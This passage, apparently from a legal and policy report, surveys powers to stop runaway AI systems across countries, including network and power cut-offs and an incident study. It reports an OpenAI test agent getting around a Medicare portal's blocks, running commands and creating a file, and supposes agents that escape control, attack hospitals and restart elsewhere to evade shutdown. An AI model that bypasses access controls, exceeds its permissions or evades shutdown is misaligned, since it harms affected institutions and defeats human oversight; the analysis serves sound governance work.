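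Regulators have also used such powers on AI. California suspended the permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company, in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Two months later, Tesla recalled about two million cars because of weaknesses in their driver-assistance system. The recall was a software update that added warnings and restrictions, and the cars stayed on the road. Regulators can sometimes reduce a danger this way without withdrawing the whole system.

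Some American agencies rely more on the courts. A workplace safety inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the site, so the Secretary of Labor has to ask a federal judge for an order. The Environmental Protection Agency can issue its own emergency order under the Clean Air Act if going to court first is not practicable, but the order normally lasts no more than 60 days.

Courts may block a suspension that is too broad. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A federal judge blocked the suspension because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew it and issued a second one with much the same effect, which an appeals court later ruled was not contempt of court. An AI regulator that suspended every company's agents after one company's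 agents escaped could expect a similar lawsuit.

The main gap in these powers is that they are divided by industry, while a general-purpose agent does not belong to any one industry. For example, a health regulator could tell a hospital to stop using an AI system to read X-rays, but could not use that power against a company whose agent was attacking the hospital from outside.

### Directions to companies during an incident

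In 2021, Australia's Parliament added Part 3A to the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, which covers sectors such as health care, energy, communications and data storage. Under Part 3A, the responsible minister can authorise a senior official to demand information from a company or direct it to take a specific step. Disobeying such a direction can lead to up to two years in prison.

If a direction would not be enough, the minister can ask the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-intelligence agency, to intervene. The prime minister and the defence minister must both agree to the request. The agency can then alter software or disconnect a computer from its network without the company's consent. Amendments in 2024 extended the power to give directions beyond cyber incidents, but the agency can still intervene only in a cyber incident.

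These are powers of last resort, though ministers do not have to declare a national emergency to use them. The incident must affect, or be likely to affect, critical infrastructure and create a material risk of serious harm to Australia's social or economic stability, defence or national security. There must also be no other regulatory system that could provide a practical and effective response. A direction to act or an intervention also requires that the company be unwilling or unable to deal with the incident properly. An authorisation lasts up to 20 days. The minister must normally consult the company first, unless the delay would make the response less effective.

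The powers would suit an AI agent disabling Australian hospitals from an Australian data centre. They would probably not have covered the OpenAI agent that breached the Medicare statistics portal, because the harm seems too limited. Ministers could not have acted quickly in any case, because OpenAI waited a month to tell them. If the agent in the Irish example ran in Sydney and harmed only Kenyan hospitals, the minister would struggle to show a serious risk to Australia. British ministers would face the same problem under the Civil Contingencies Act.

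South Korea has an emergency shutdown rule that names the technology more directly. Under Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can require developers, providers and users to activate an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". They must comply unless they have good cause not to. Perez doesn't mention that an emergency must be declared first, so an agency could in principle act within hours.

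However, the science minister can only recommend that companies build an emergency shutdown function, so an agency could order a company to activate a function it never built. Perez also doubts that the power could work in a real emergency, because it is spread across the central government and no institution is responsible for using it. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister order a company to stop violating its safety duties, but only after an investigation.

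Under a Vietnamese law in force since March 2026, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall an AI system after a serious incident, and government agencies can require a suspension when necessary. Because these powers apply only after an incident, they are better suited to limiting damage than to preventing it.

The United States has no close equivalent. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities, and require companies to put certain orders first, to promote national defence. The Act's definition of "national defence" includes protecting critical infrastructure, and the President can use the Act without declaring a national emergency. In 2020 President Trump used it to make General Motors produce ventilators. In 2023 President Biden used it to require developers to report on the training of very large AI models, a requirement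 Trump revoked in 2025.

To stop an AI system under this Act, the President would have to argue that he can allocate computing capacity away from the system. That stretches a law meant mainly to get things made and delivered. He could more easily use it to make security and cloud companies put the affected hospitals ahead of other customers. Most of the Act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them, so they may have lapsed.

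### Court injunctions

A judge can order a company to stop an AI system if somebody brings a suitable legal claim. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), describes the courts as the realistic route to a shutdown in the United States if private companies will not act voluntarily. To get an injunction before trial, the claimant must show that they will probably win and will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order. The judge also weighs the harm to the other side and the public interest. In an urgent case, a federal judge can issue a temporary order before hearing from the defendant, for up to 14 days with a possible extension.

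Courts have issued such orders against harmful software. In April 2011 the Justice Department went to court over Coreflood, a program that criminals had planted on many computers to steal financial information. A federal judge allowed the government to replace the servers controlling the program and to send infected computers in the United States a command to stop running it. A similar order could help against an AI agent that depended on identifiable servers. But investigators must first find those servers and persuade a judge, and as Perez notes, the harm may continue in the meantime.

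Establishing a legal claim may be harder than showing that an AI system is dangerous. American law lets victims of computer break-ins sue for an injunction, but generally only if somebody broke in knowingly or intentionally. If an AI agent attacked a hospital without instructions, its developer could argue that nobody intended the attack. That defence would be much weaker if the company kept the agent running after learning what it was doing. The hospital could also claim negligence or public nuisance.

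It is also hard to check whether a company has obeyed an order to delete an AI model, because an outsider cannot easily confirm that no copy survives. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete facial-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. The Commission relied on the company's sworn statement that it had done so.

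### Disconnecting the network

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses to an AI system that has escaped its operator's control as a ladder with six rungs:

1. The developer or the business using the system detects and monitors the problem.
2. The developer or cloud provider voluntarily disconnects the system from the network or cancels its credentials, such as passwords and digital keys.
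3. The developer shuts down the model.
4. The data centre's operator shuts down the facility.
5. The government compels network companies to disconnect it.
6. A utility, grid operator or government cuts its electricity.

The later steps are less precise and usually more disruptive. Data centres often serve many customers, so disconnecting a whole building could take a clinic's records offline along with the dangerous system. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, also recommends gradual escalation when an AI system is actively working against human control, from isolating particular targets to cutting networks to shutting down power and production. For accidents, such as several systems interacting too fast for people to intervene, he prefers automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. Companies could install these without waiting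 for new emergency powers.

The United States may not have the legal authority to compel network disconnection. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the President close radio stations after proclaiming a national emergency, if he considers it necessary for national security or defence. He can close wire or cable communication facilities only after proclaiming a state or threat of war involving the United States. Data centres mainly use fibre-optic cables, so the stricter rule would probably apply to them.

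An attack by a hostile government's AI agents might amount to a threat of war. If an American company lost control of its own agent, it would be much harder to call that a threat of war, even if the damage were the same. Nobody has tested how a law from 1934 applies to a data centre. The government would also have to compensate the owners of any facilities it closed.

Disconnecting the facility from the internet could take longer than signing the order, because officials would have to reach every company that provides a connection. A single missed connection could leave the system online. Colgan and colleagues describe the available legal powers as "ill-suited, untested, or both".

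### Disconnecting the power

Colgan and colleagues conclude that if the US government decided tomorrow to stop an AI system by cutting its electricity, neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly within the law.

In the example behind this conclusion, a medium-sized company adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented space at a data centre. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and begins to extract payments. The original developer has no control over the adapted agent, and the company's own monitoring has shown nothing wrong. The system is dangerous and its location can be identified, but the threat is not so extreme that everyone would agree to ignore the law, as officials might if civilisation were obviously at risk.

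Neither of the two sections of the Federal Power Act that look relevant fits this example well. Section 202(c) lets the Energy Secretary act on his own finding of an emergency, such as a shortage of electricity, without a presidential declaration. He can then order temporary connections and the generation or delivery of power. The section's main purpose is to keep electricity flowing, so it is a weak basis for cutting off one customer. During a winter storm in January 2026, the Energy Department used it to let the Texas grid operator call on backup generators at data centres. That relieved the grid, but data centres can keep operating on their own generators.

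Section 215A is closer to an emergency stop power. The President must first declare a "grid security emergency" in writing, for example because of a malicious electronic attack that could disrupt essential parts of the grid. The Energy Secretary can then order emergency measures without notice or a hearing, for up to 15 days at a time. If an AI agent attacked the electricity system, the Secretary might order a utility to disconnect the data centre running the agent. But the measures must protect or restore the reliability of the grid, so the section would not cover an agent that attacked only hospitals. An attack that no person ordered also might not count as "malicious".

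Texas has a more direct power over data centres. A 2025 law lets utilities forcibly disconnect large, noncritical industrial users during grid emergencies, pv magazine reports. The law exists to keep electricity flowing to as many people as possible, so a dangerous AI system would not by itself activate it. But it shows that legislators can prepare utilities in advance to disconnect a data centre. A separate law could let utilities use the same equipment in an AI emergency.

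The Texas law may also make a later AI shutdown harder. An executive at Bloom Energy told pv magazine's sister publication that sudden power cuts were "simply unsustainable" for data centres that have promised customers continuous service. Bloom Energy sells on-site power equipment, so it benefits from that argument. But companies that accept it will install more of their own generators, and disconnecting them from the grid will then achieve less. Colgan and colleagues mention two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. An effective order would therefore have to cover the generators too, so officials would need the operator's cooperation or a legal right to enter the site.

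Officials also need to know which building to disconnect. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the places that could run one are smaller, more numerous and harder to notice. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, argue that governments need to know where AI chips are before they can inspect them or shut them down. They see no technological obstacle to tracking chip shipments or inspecting data centres, but they rate chips that securely report their own location as far from ready. A government could therefore start a register of large data centres now, though it might miss a small site like the one in the Brown example.

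Even if officials found the right building, cutting its power would not stop an agent that can quickly re-establish itself elsewhere, as Colgan and colleagues acknowledge. Cutting power is most useful when the system depends on particular hardware and its operator will not cooperate.

A sudden stop can also cause harm. Perez gives the example of a crude oil train parked for the night above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic in July 2013. Firefighters put out a fire in the locomotive and left its engine off, as railway instructions directed. Without the engine running, the air brakes slowly lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. An AI system that manages hospital equipment or an electricity network might similarly need to hand over its work before anyone cuts its power.

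Shutting down whole power networks would do far more damage than shutting down one building. Gruetzemacher reserves such measures for the most severe class of incident, in which decision-makers accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. He also warns that restoring power before removing the threat could let the incident start again. Governments can limit the harm by protecting supplies of food, medicine and electricity in advance, which would also make a necessary shutdown easier to authorise.

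### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez has also studied how often people use any of these tools. He took roughly 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms involving AI. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified each case independently, and Perez resolved their disagreements using rules he had set in advance. He excluded 187 cases in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

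Nobody stopped the system in 972 of those cases, or about 80 percent. The other 241 cases divide as follows:

| What stopped the system | Cases |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from an agency or the executive | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| An automatic technical stop inside the system | 32 |

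Agencies, governments and courts together accounted for 99 stops, about 8 percent of all cases. The built-in technical stop, the kind closest to the popular idea of a kill switch, was the rarest.

The 80 percent figure needs some caution. The database collects things that went wrong, so it probably misses many cases in which somebody stopped a system before it caused harm. Perez also did not count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm was already complete, so a company that removed a faulty product the day after an accident could appear in the "no stop" group. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80 percent of cases, but they agreed on whether a stop would have been feasible in only about 60 percent.

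Perez found 632 cases in which a stop was possible in principle but unavailable at the time. He attributes 506 of them to missing legal or institutional authority and the other 126 to missing technology. Much of the difference comes from his decision to treat deepfakes and similar content on platforms as a legal problem. He acknowledges that reliably screening such content before publication is not technically feasible, so another researcher might classify many of those cases as technical.

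The pattern reverses among autonomous systems. Of the 35 cases in which a stop was possible but unavailable, 30 lacked the technology and only five lacked legal authority. The sample is small, and most of the 30 cases involved vehicles or robots, so it is weak evidence about software agents like those that escaped in 2026. Perez found resistance to a stop in only two of the 1,213 cases in the database.

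His separate survey of 40 laws and standards found binding requirements or powers to stop AI in only seven: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean laws and Vietnam's AI law. The 40 include 13 American state laws on companion chatbots, which Perez counts separately although they address much the same problem. Counting them as one entry would raise the share from 17.5 to 25 percent. He also left out older laws for particular industries, such as vehicle codes, so the survey does not show that governments lack stop powers in the other 33 cases.

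Of the seven, only the EU, Vietnamese and older Korean laws provide for stopping an AI system in operation. The others mainly affect a service or its use, for example by suspending a chatbot or cancelling a customer's licence. In the EU, the company using a high-risk system is responsible for stopping it while it is running, and public authorities rely mainly on market powers such as recall. None of the forty instruments covers the servers, processors or power supply that keep an agent running, or provides for stopping it at several of these points at once.

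When an AI agent depends on several companies, one company might not be able to carry out a stop order alone. The AI Kill Switch Act would require each developer to keep a working means of shutdown, but for such an agent, developers, cloud providers and data-centre operators would also have to agree in advance who acts first.

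## What a state can do when the company or the computers are abroad

A stop order works only if the government that issues it can force someone to comply. Kenya could pass a law banning AI agents anywhere in the world from attacking Kenyan hospitals, and the law would probably be valid. But Kenyan police could not enter an Irish data centre to enforce it, and an American developer with no staff, money or customers in Kenya could ignore a fine.

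### Making rules and enforcing them

International law separates the power to make rules for conduct abroad from the power to enforce them there. In the classic case, the French steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish ship on the high seas in 1926, killing eight Turkish citizens. Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch after he landed in Constantinople. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), ruled for Turkey. It left states wide freedom to apply their laws to events abroad, but held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a treaty or custom permits it.

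A state usually needs some link to conduct abroad before it legislates on it, such as the nationality of the person responsible or harm on its own territory. Damage to Kenyan hospitals, for example, would give Kenya that link. Collecting a penalty from a foreign company is harder. Surfshark (2026) describes Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, as the only company in its analysis that ignored European regulators' penalties. American courts traditionally refuse to enforce other countries' fines, so those regulators depend on finding Clearview assets in Europe.

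A state can sometimes reach computers abroad through a company at home. In 2013 American prosecutors obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. An appeals court held that the warrant did not extend to Ireland, but in 2018 Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires providers under American jurisdiction to hand over data wherever they keep it. Congress could also require an American developer to shut down its own system in an Irish data centre, without sending officials there. A state such as Kenya lacks this option unless the developer has a business there.

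Governments disagree about whether officials may remotely disable a computer in another country. France says a foreign state's cyber operation can breach French sovereignty if it has effects on French territory. The United Kingdom has argued since 2018 that no separate rule of sovereignty forbids every such operation. On the French view, Kenyan investigators who logged in to the Irish servers and deleted the agent would probably break international law unless they had Ireland's consent or a recognised legal excuse.

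### The Medicare portal case

Australia dealt with a mild version of this problem in 2026. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent first failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then retrieved public and non-public data from a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

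Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the Medicare portal had repeatedly refused requests from OpenAI's agent and the agent "found a way around those blocks", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Some security researchers doubted that this was a hack. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, found that the portal's archived code sent visitors to a guest entrance that required no login. But according to OpenAI's notice to the government, later made public, the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account, read internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

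The harm was small, but the government learned of it very late:

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing past tests. |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for cybersecurity tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived. |
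| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability. |
| About 19 September | The news reaches the Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator. |
| 24 September | Albanese announces the breach. |

OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The company was responsible for most of the delay after its discovery in August, but the government was responsible for the nine days its email took to reach the Prime Minister's office. An emergency panel that relied on the same inbox would have faced the same delay.

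On 6 October, a parliamentary inquiry into AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney. Sam Altman declined to appear, and the company sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who apologised. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that OpenAI was reviewing tests back to November 2025 for other breaches. Asked why nobody had contacted ministers, Kwon said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He added that real-time monitoring had since let OpenAI report another hack to the New South Wales government within 48 hours.

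Australia could compel very little of this. A parliamentary committee has no practical way to force a witness to travel from California. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the inquiry that they could choose whether to report a breach by their agents, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The agent had also finished its work almost three months before the government heard about it, so there was nothing left to stop. Australia could act directly on its own computers. The portal was offline by late September, and the responsible minister asked officials to move its data to a better-protected site.

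OpenAI's location would not by itself defeat an Australian prosecution, because the Criminal Code's offence of unauthorised access to restricted data covers conduct abroad that has a result in Australia. But data is restricted only if it is behind some kind of access control, so the portal's guest entrance would help the defence. Prosecutors must also prove a guilty state of mind. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), points out that an AI agent cannot legally hold intent or knowledge. Prosecutors would have to attribute the intent to the company, which is very difficult if the company did not direct or foresee what the agent did.

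Australian investigators would also need records from the United States. Since January 2024, an agreement between the two countries has let Australian authorities send some orders for data directly to American providers. They may not use it to target American persons, including companies, so they would have to request the records under a mutual legal assistance treaty, which lets one government ask another to collect evidence for a criminal case. Such requests go through the US Justice Department, can require an American judge's approval and often take months. The treaty would help Australia prove what an agent had done, but it does not provide a way to stop one.

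The Australian Federal Police told the inquiry that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It remains unclear whether the agent broke any current law, McGuirk (2026) writes in *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*. The HeadTopics article claims that it broke none, which is more definite than the evidence allows.

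On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident but did not publish the review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) notes that one recommendation is only to "consider" mandatory reporting within a fixed time. Albanese, however, promised to require it. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government will also consider a crime of "failure to prevent" for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. That would avoid much of the difficulty over intent, because prosecutors could focus on the company's precautions instead of the agent's state of mind.

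The Australian government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027, with a new regulator to enforce it. McGuirk reports that the standards would apply to all frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia. This condition could give Australia influence over tests in California if the developer values its Australian business, but it would have little effect on a developer with no business in Australia.

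### Market access, blocking and sanctions

An affected state's strongest tool is often control over its own market. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then added privacy information and age checks so that it could restore the service about four weeks later. The authority fined the company in 2024, but an Italian court annulled the fine in 2026, as Surfshark reports.

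Kenya is a smaller market for most AI companies, and a developer might prefer to leave. Kenya would have more influence if several African countries imposed the same conditions together. Physical investment also gives a state influence. OpenAI is involved in building a large data centre near Sydney, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). HeadTopics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters* reports that Australia wants more such investment, partly to keep AI available if a conflict makes foreign hosting difficult. Australian courts and police could also act against a data centre in Sydney. But a government competing for investment may hesitate to threaten investors.

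A state can also order its network companies to block traffic from a foreign system, if national law allows it. Kenya could do this within hours and without Ireland's permission, since the companies and cables are in Kenya. Blocking an Irish data centre would also cut Kenya off from every other service there, and an agent might still reach the hospitals through computers in a third country. The hospitals would still need to remove anything the agent had left on their networks.

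Sanctions work more slowly. They typically freeze the assets a person or company holds in the country and forbid residents to do business with that person or company. In January 2024 Australia used its cyber sanctions for the first time, against a Russian man it held responsible for the 2022 theft of data from the health insurer Medibank. That breach affected about 9.7 million customers, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Sanctions against a leading AI developer would be a much bigger step, because Australian businesses and hospitals that use its models would lose access to them, and the United States might retaliate.

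### The duty to prevent harm from one's territory

An affected state may also have a claim against the hosting state. In the *Corfu Channel* case, two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters in October 1946, and more than 40 sailors died. The ICJ held Albania responsible because it must have known about the minelaying and had not warned the ships, though the Court did not find that Albania had laid the mines. The Court also ruled against Britain, which had swept the channel three weeks later without Albania's consent, partly to collect evidence. Even a state that has suffered a serious wrong may not enter another state's territory without consent to deal with the danger.

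An earlier arbitration concerned a private company's smelter at Trail, in western Canada, which released sulphur dioxide that drifted across the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. The dispute began in the 1920s. In 1941 the *Trail Smelter* tribunal held that a state may not permit the use of its territory to cause such injury to another state, if the consequences are serious and the evidence is "clear and convincing". Canada had to pay compensation, and the tribunal set limits on how the smelter could operate.

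Lawyers call the resulting duty "due diligence". A state meets it by making reasonable efforts, even if they fail. Ireland would not breach the duty merely because an agent attacked Kenya from Irish soil, but it might if it knew about the attack, could have stopped it and did nothing.

Governments disagree about how far the duty of due diligence applies to computers. In 2015, a UN group of government experts recommended, as a voluntary norm, that states not knowingly let their territory be used for internationally wrongful acts involving information technology. The Netherlands and Finland consider due diligence binding in cyberspace. New Zealand said in 2020 that it was not yet convinced that a binding duty specific to cyberspace existed.

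If the AI system is private, Ireland could also argue that nobody used its territory for an internationally wrongful act. *Corfu Channel* concerned acts "contrary to the rights of other States", and a company does not normally violate international law when its software breaks into a hospital. Kenya would answer that serious harm was enough in *Trail Smelter*. Kenya's argument seems stronger if patients die than if an agent only copies statistics. It is unclear whether the United States has a similar duty when the developer is American but the computers are elsewhere, although the developer may be able to stop the agent from its American offices.

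Kenya could probably sue Ireland over this at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), because both countries have accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance, with some exceptions. The United States ended its general acceptance in the 1980s, so Kenya could sue it there only with its consent or under a treaty that gives the Court jurisdiction. The ICJ can order urgent measures before it hears the full case. In March 1999 it did so within about a day, after Germany asked it to stop the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, in Arizona. The Court ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to prevent the execution, but Arizona executed him the same day. In 2001 the Court confirmed that such orders are binding.

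### Countermeasures and necessity

If Ireland breached its duty, Kenya could respond with countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts that international law excuses because they respond to another state's breach. The UN's International Law Commission set out the conditions in 2001, and states and courts widely follow them. Kenya must aim to make Ireland comply, not to punish it. The response must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. It may not involve armed force or violate fundamental human rights. Kenya would normally have to ask Ireland to comply and offer to negotiate first, but it could take urgent steps to protect its rights without giving notice or offering talks. It would have to stop once Ireland complied.

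Kenya could, for example, suspend a trade concession it owes Ireland. It might also remotely disable the agent on the Irish servers, which would address the danger more directly. But Kenya may take such measures only against a state that has breached a duty. A private developer's conduct is not enough unless the state directed or controlled it, adopted it as its own, or failed in a separate duty. If Kenya acted on a mistaken judgment that Ireland had breached its duty, Kenya would itself be responsible for an unlawful act.

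The plea of necessity does not require a breach by another state, so it could apply even if Ireland was doing its best. A state can invoke it only if its action is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The action must not seriously damage an essential interest of the other state, and the state must not have contributed substantially to the danger. In 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a tanker registered in Liberia, ran aground off Cornwall outside British waters. Britain bombed the wreck to burn the oil, and no state protested. The Commission cites the incident as an example of necessity, although Britain did not plead it.

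Courts apply the conditions strictly. Hungary used the plea of necessity to justify abandoning its part of a dam project with Czechoslovakia, because it feared damage to the environment and to Budapest's drinking water. The ICJ rejected the argument in 1997, finding that the dangers were uncertain or not imminent and that Hungary had other ways to deal with them.

Kenya would therefore have to show that blocking traffic, disconnecting the hospitals' networks and calling the Irish authorities had failed or would take too long. Its case would fail if its operation also disabled Irish ambulance services running on the same servers. Even if the plea succeeded, Kenya might owe compensation for the damage. Australia could not have used the plea for the Medicare portal incident, because the harm was minor and had already ended, and the portal's weak security had probably contributed to it.

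### What a designation adds to these claims

Even after a designation, Kenya would need Irish consent or Security Council authorisation to act in Ireland. But a published finding could make Kenya's other options more effective. It would put Ireland on notice of the attack, and independent technical findings could help Kenya meet the *Trail Smelter* standard of clear and convincing evidence or show that a peril was grave and imminent. The findings could also hurt Kenya if the panel concluded that the hospitals could protect themselves by disconnecting from the internet.

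A designation could also help a state defend a ban against a complaint under trade law. The World Trade Organization's agreement on services limits how members may restrict foreign suppliers. It makes an exception for action that a state considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in an "emergency in international relations". The United States has long argued that each state decides for itself whether this exception applies.

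In *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), a WTO panel disagreed while interpreting the same words in the agreement on goods. Ukraine had complained about Russian restrictions on goods passing through Russia. The panel held that it could check objectively whether an emergency existed, and found that one did. It noted a UN General Assembly resolution recognising that the situation between the two countries involved armed conflict. The resolution did not bind the panel but served as evidence, and an AI designation might do the same.

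But the word "emergency" in a designation would not settle the matter. In 2022 another panel described an emergency in international relations as a breakdown, or near-breakdown, in relations between states. An American company's loss of control over its own agent might not cause one, especially if the United States was helping Kenya. Kenya would probably do better with the ordinary exception for measures necessary to protect human life or health. It would have to show that no less restrictive measure was reasonably available that would protect the hospitals equally well. A panel recommendation to suspend the model would be useful evidence. If the Security Council had ordered the suspension, Kenya could rely on a separate exception for actions taken to meet UN Charter obligations.

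### A worked example with three states

Suppose a customer of the American developer uses the developer's AI model to run the agent in Ireland that disables the Kenyan hospitals. An international panel designates the event an emergency and recommends suspending the AI model for 14 days. The recommendation is not binding, and Ireland has no statute, like the model clause, that would let an AI authority order the suspension. The table gives each state's best lawful option.

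| State | If the United States accepts the designation | If the United States rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| United States (home state) | Ask the developer to cancel the customer's access and suspend the model | Publish its reasons, and ask the developer to cut off this customer without suspending the model for everyone |
| Ireland (hosting state) | Ask the data centre to isolate the agent, preserve the evidence and go to court if it refuses | Do the same, since it does not need American permission |
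| Kenya (affected state) | Block the traffic and send its evidence to both governments | Block the traffic, seek an injunction in Ireland and warn Ireland of a claim at the ICJ |

If the United States accepts, the quickest solution is probably to telephone the developer, which could stop the agent within minutes if the customer reaches the model through the developer's servers. If the customer runs its own copy, the Irish data centre is probably the best place to act. American officials might not be able to force a reluctant developer to suspend the model. The AI Kill Switch Act would give them that power if Congress passed it, and would require a company that used its shutdown mechanism to report this within 15 days (Faegre Drinker, 2026). Kenya would benefit from the report only if the American government shared it.

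An American rejection would remove pressure on the developer, but Irish officials could still act against the computers in Ireland if they had a domestic legal basis, such as a court order. Police might also get a warrant to seize the servers as evidence of a computer crime if they had grounds to suspect that somebody had acted intentionally. Seizing the servers would stop any part of the agent that depended on them.

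Kenya can use Irish courts as well. A Kenyan hospital could ask the High Court in Dublin to make the data centre identify its customer, and to order the data centre and the customer to stop the agent temporarily. In urgent cases, the judge can act before hearing from the other side. The hospital would need a claim under the applicable law, such as negligence, and the designation would help prove the danger. This may be Kenya's best chance of getting a stop order that is enforceable in Ireland.

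If Ireland refused to help and its courts were too slow, Kenya's remaining options would be a case at the ICJ, countermeasures and, in an extreme situation, a plea of necessity. Kenya could defend its own networks, but it could lawfully disable the agent on Irish computers remotely only if it met the conditions for countermeasures or necessity.

### Acting alone

The best argument for acting alone is speed. Ireland could isolate the agent in an afternoon, while trying to agree on a joint response with the United States and Kenya might take days. An order limited to computers in Ireland does not intrude on any other state's territory, and Ireland can lift it if new evidence shows it was a mistake. Early action can also persuade other states to follow, as may have happened when aviation regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX one after another.

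The main objection to a local shutdown order is that the system may move to another country. Cloud customers often arrange for a second data centre to take over when the first one fails. If an Irish order shut down the servers in Dublin, the agent might restart automatically in Frankfurt, even if nobody meant to evade the order. Irish judges could reduce this risk by ordering the customer and the cloud provider not to restart the agent anywhere. Although the judges cannot send officials to Frankfurt, they can punish a company within their jurisdiction for restarting the agent there.

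Orders from different states can also contradict each other. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a developer to preserve the model's weights after an emergency order, so the developer could not obey a Kenyan court order to delete every copy. Governments sometimes create such conflicts deliberately. Since 1996 an EU regulation has forbidden European companies to comply with certain American sanctions, and the United States could pass a similar law against complying with foreign orders to suspend American models.

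These are good reasons for writing unilateral orders carefully, but not for leaving an agent running while people are in danger. Ireland could suspend the agent for 48 hours, preserve the evidence and immediately tell the United States, Kenya and any country where a backup might start. The states could then agree whether to delete the agent and when the customer may resume its work.

Police forces have already coordinated such a shutdown. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries, including the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Ukraine, took control of the servers behind Emotet, a network of infected computers that criminals used to spread other malicious software. They acted together so that the operators could not rebuild the network from servers in another country. The operation did not depend on an international designation, but it followed about two years of investigation.
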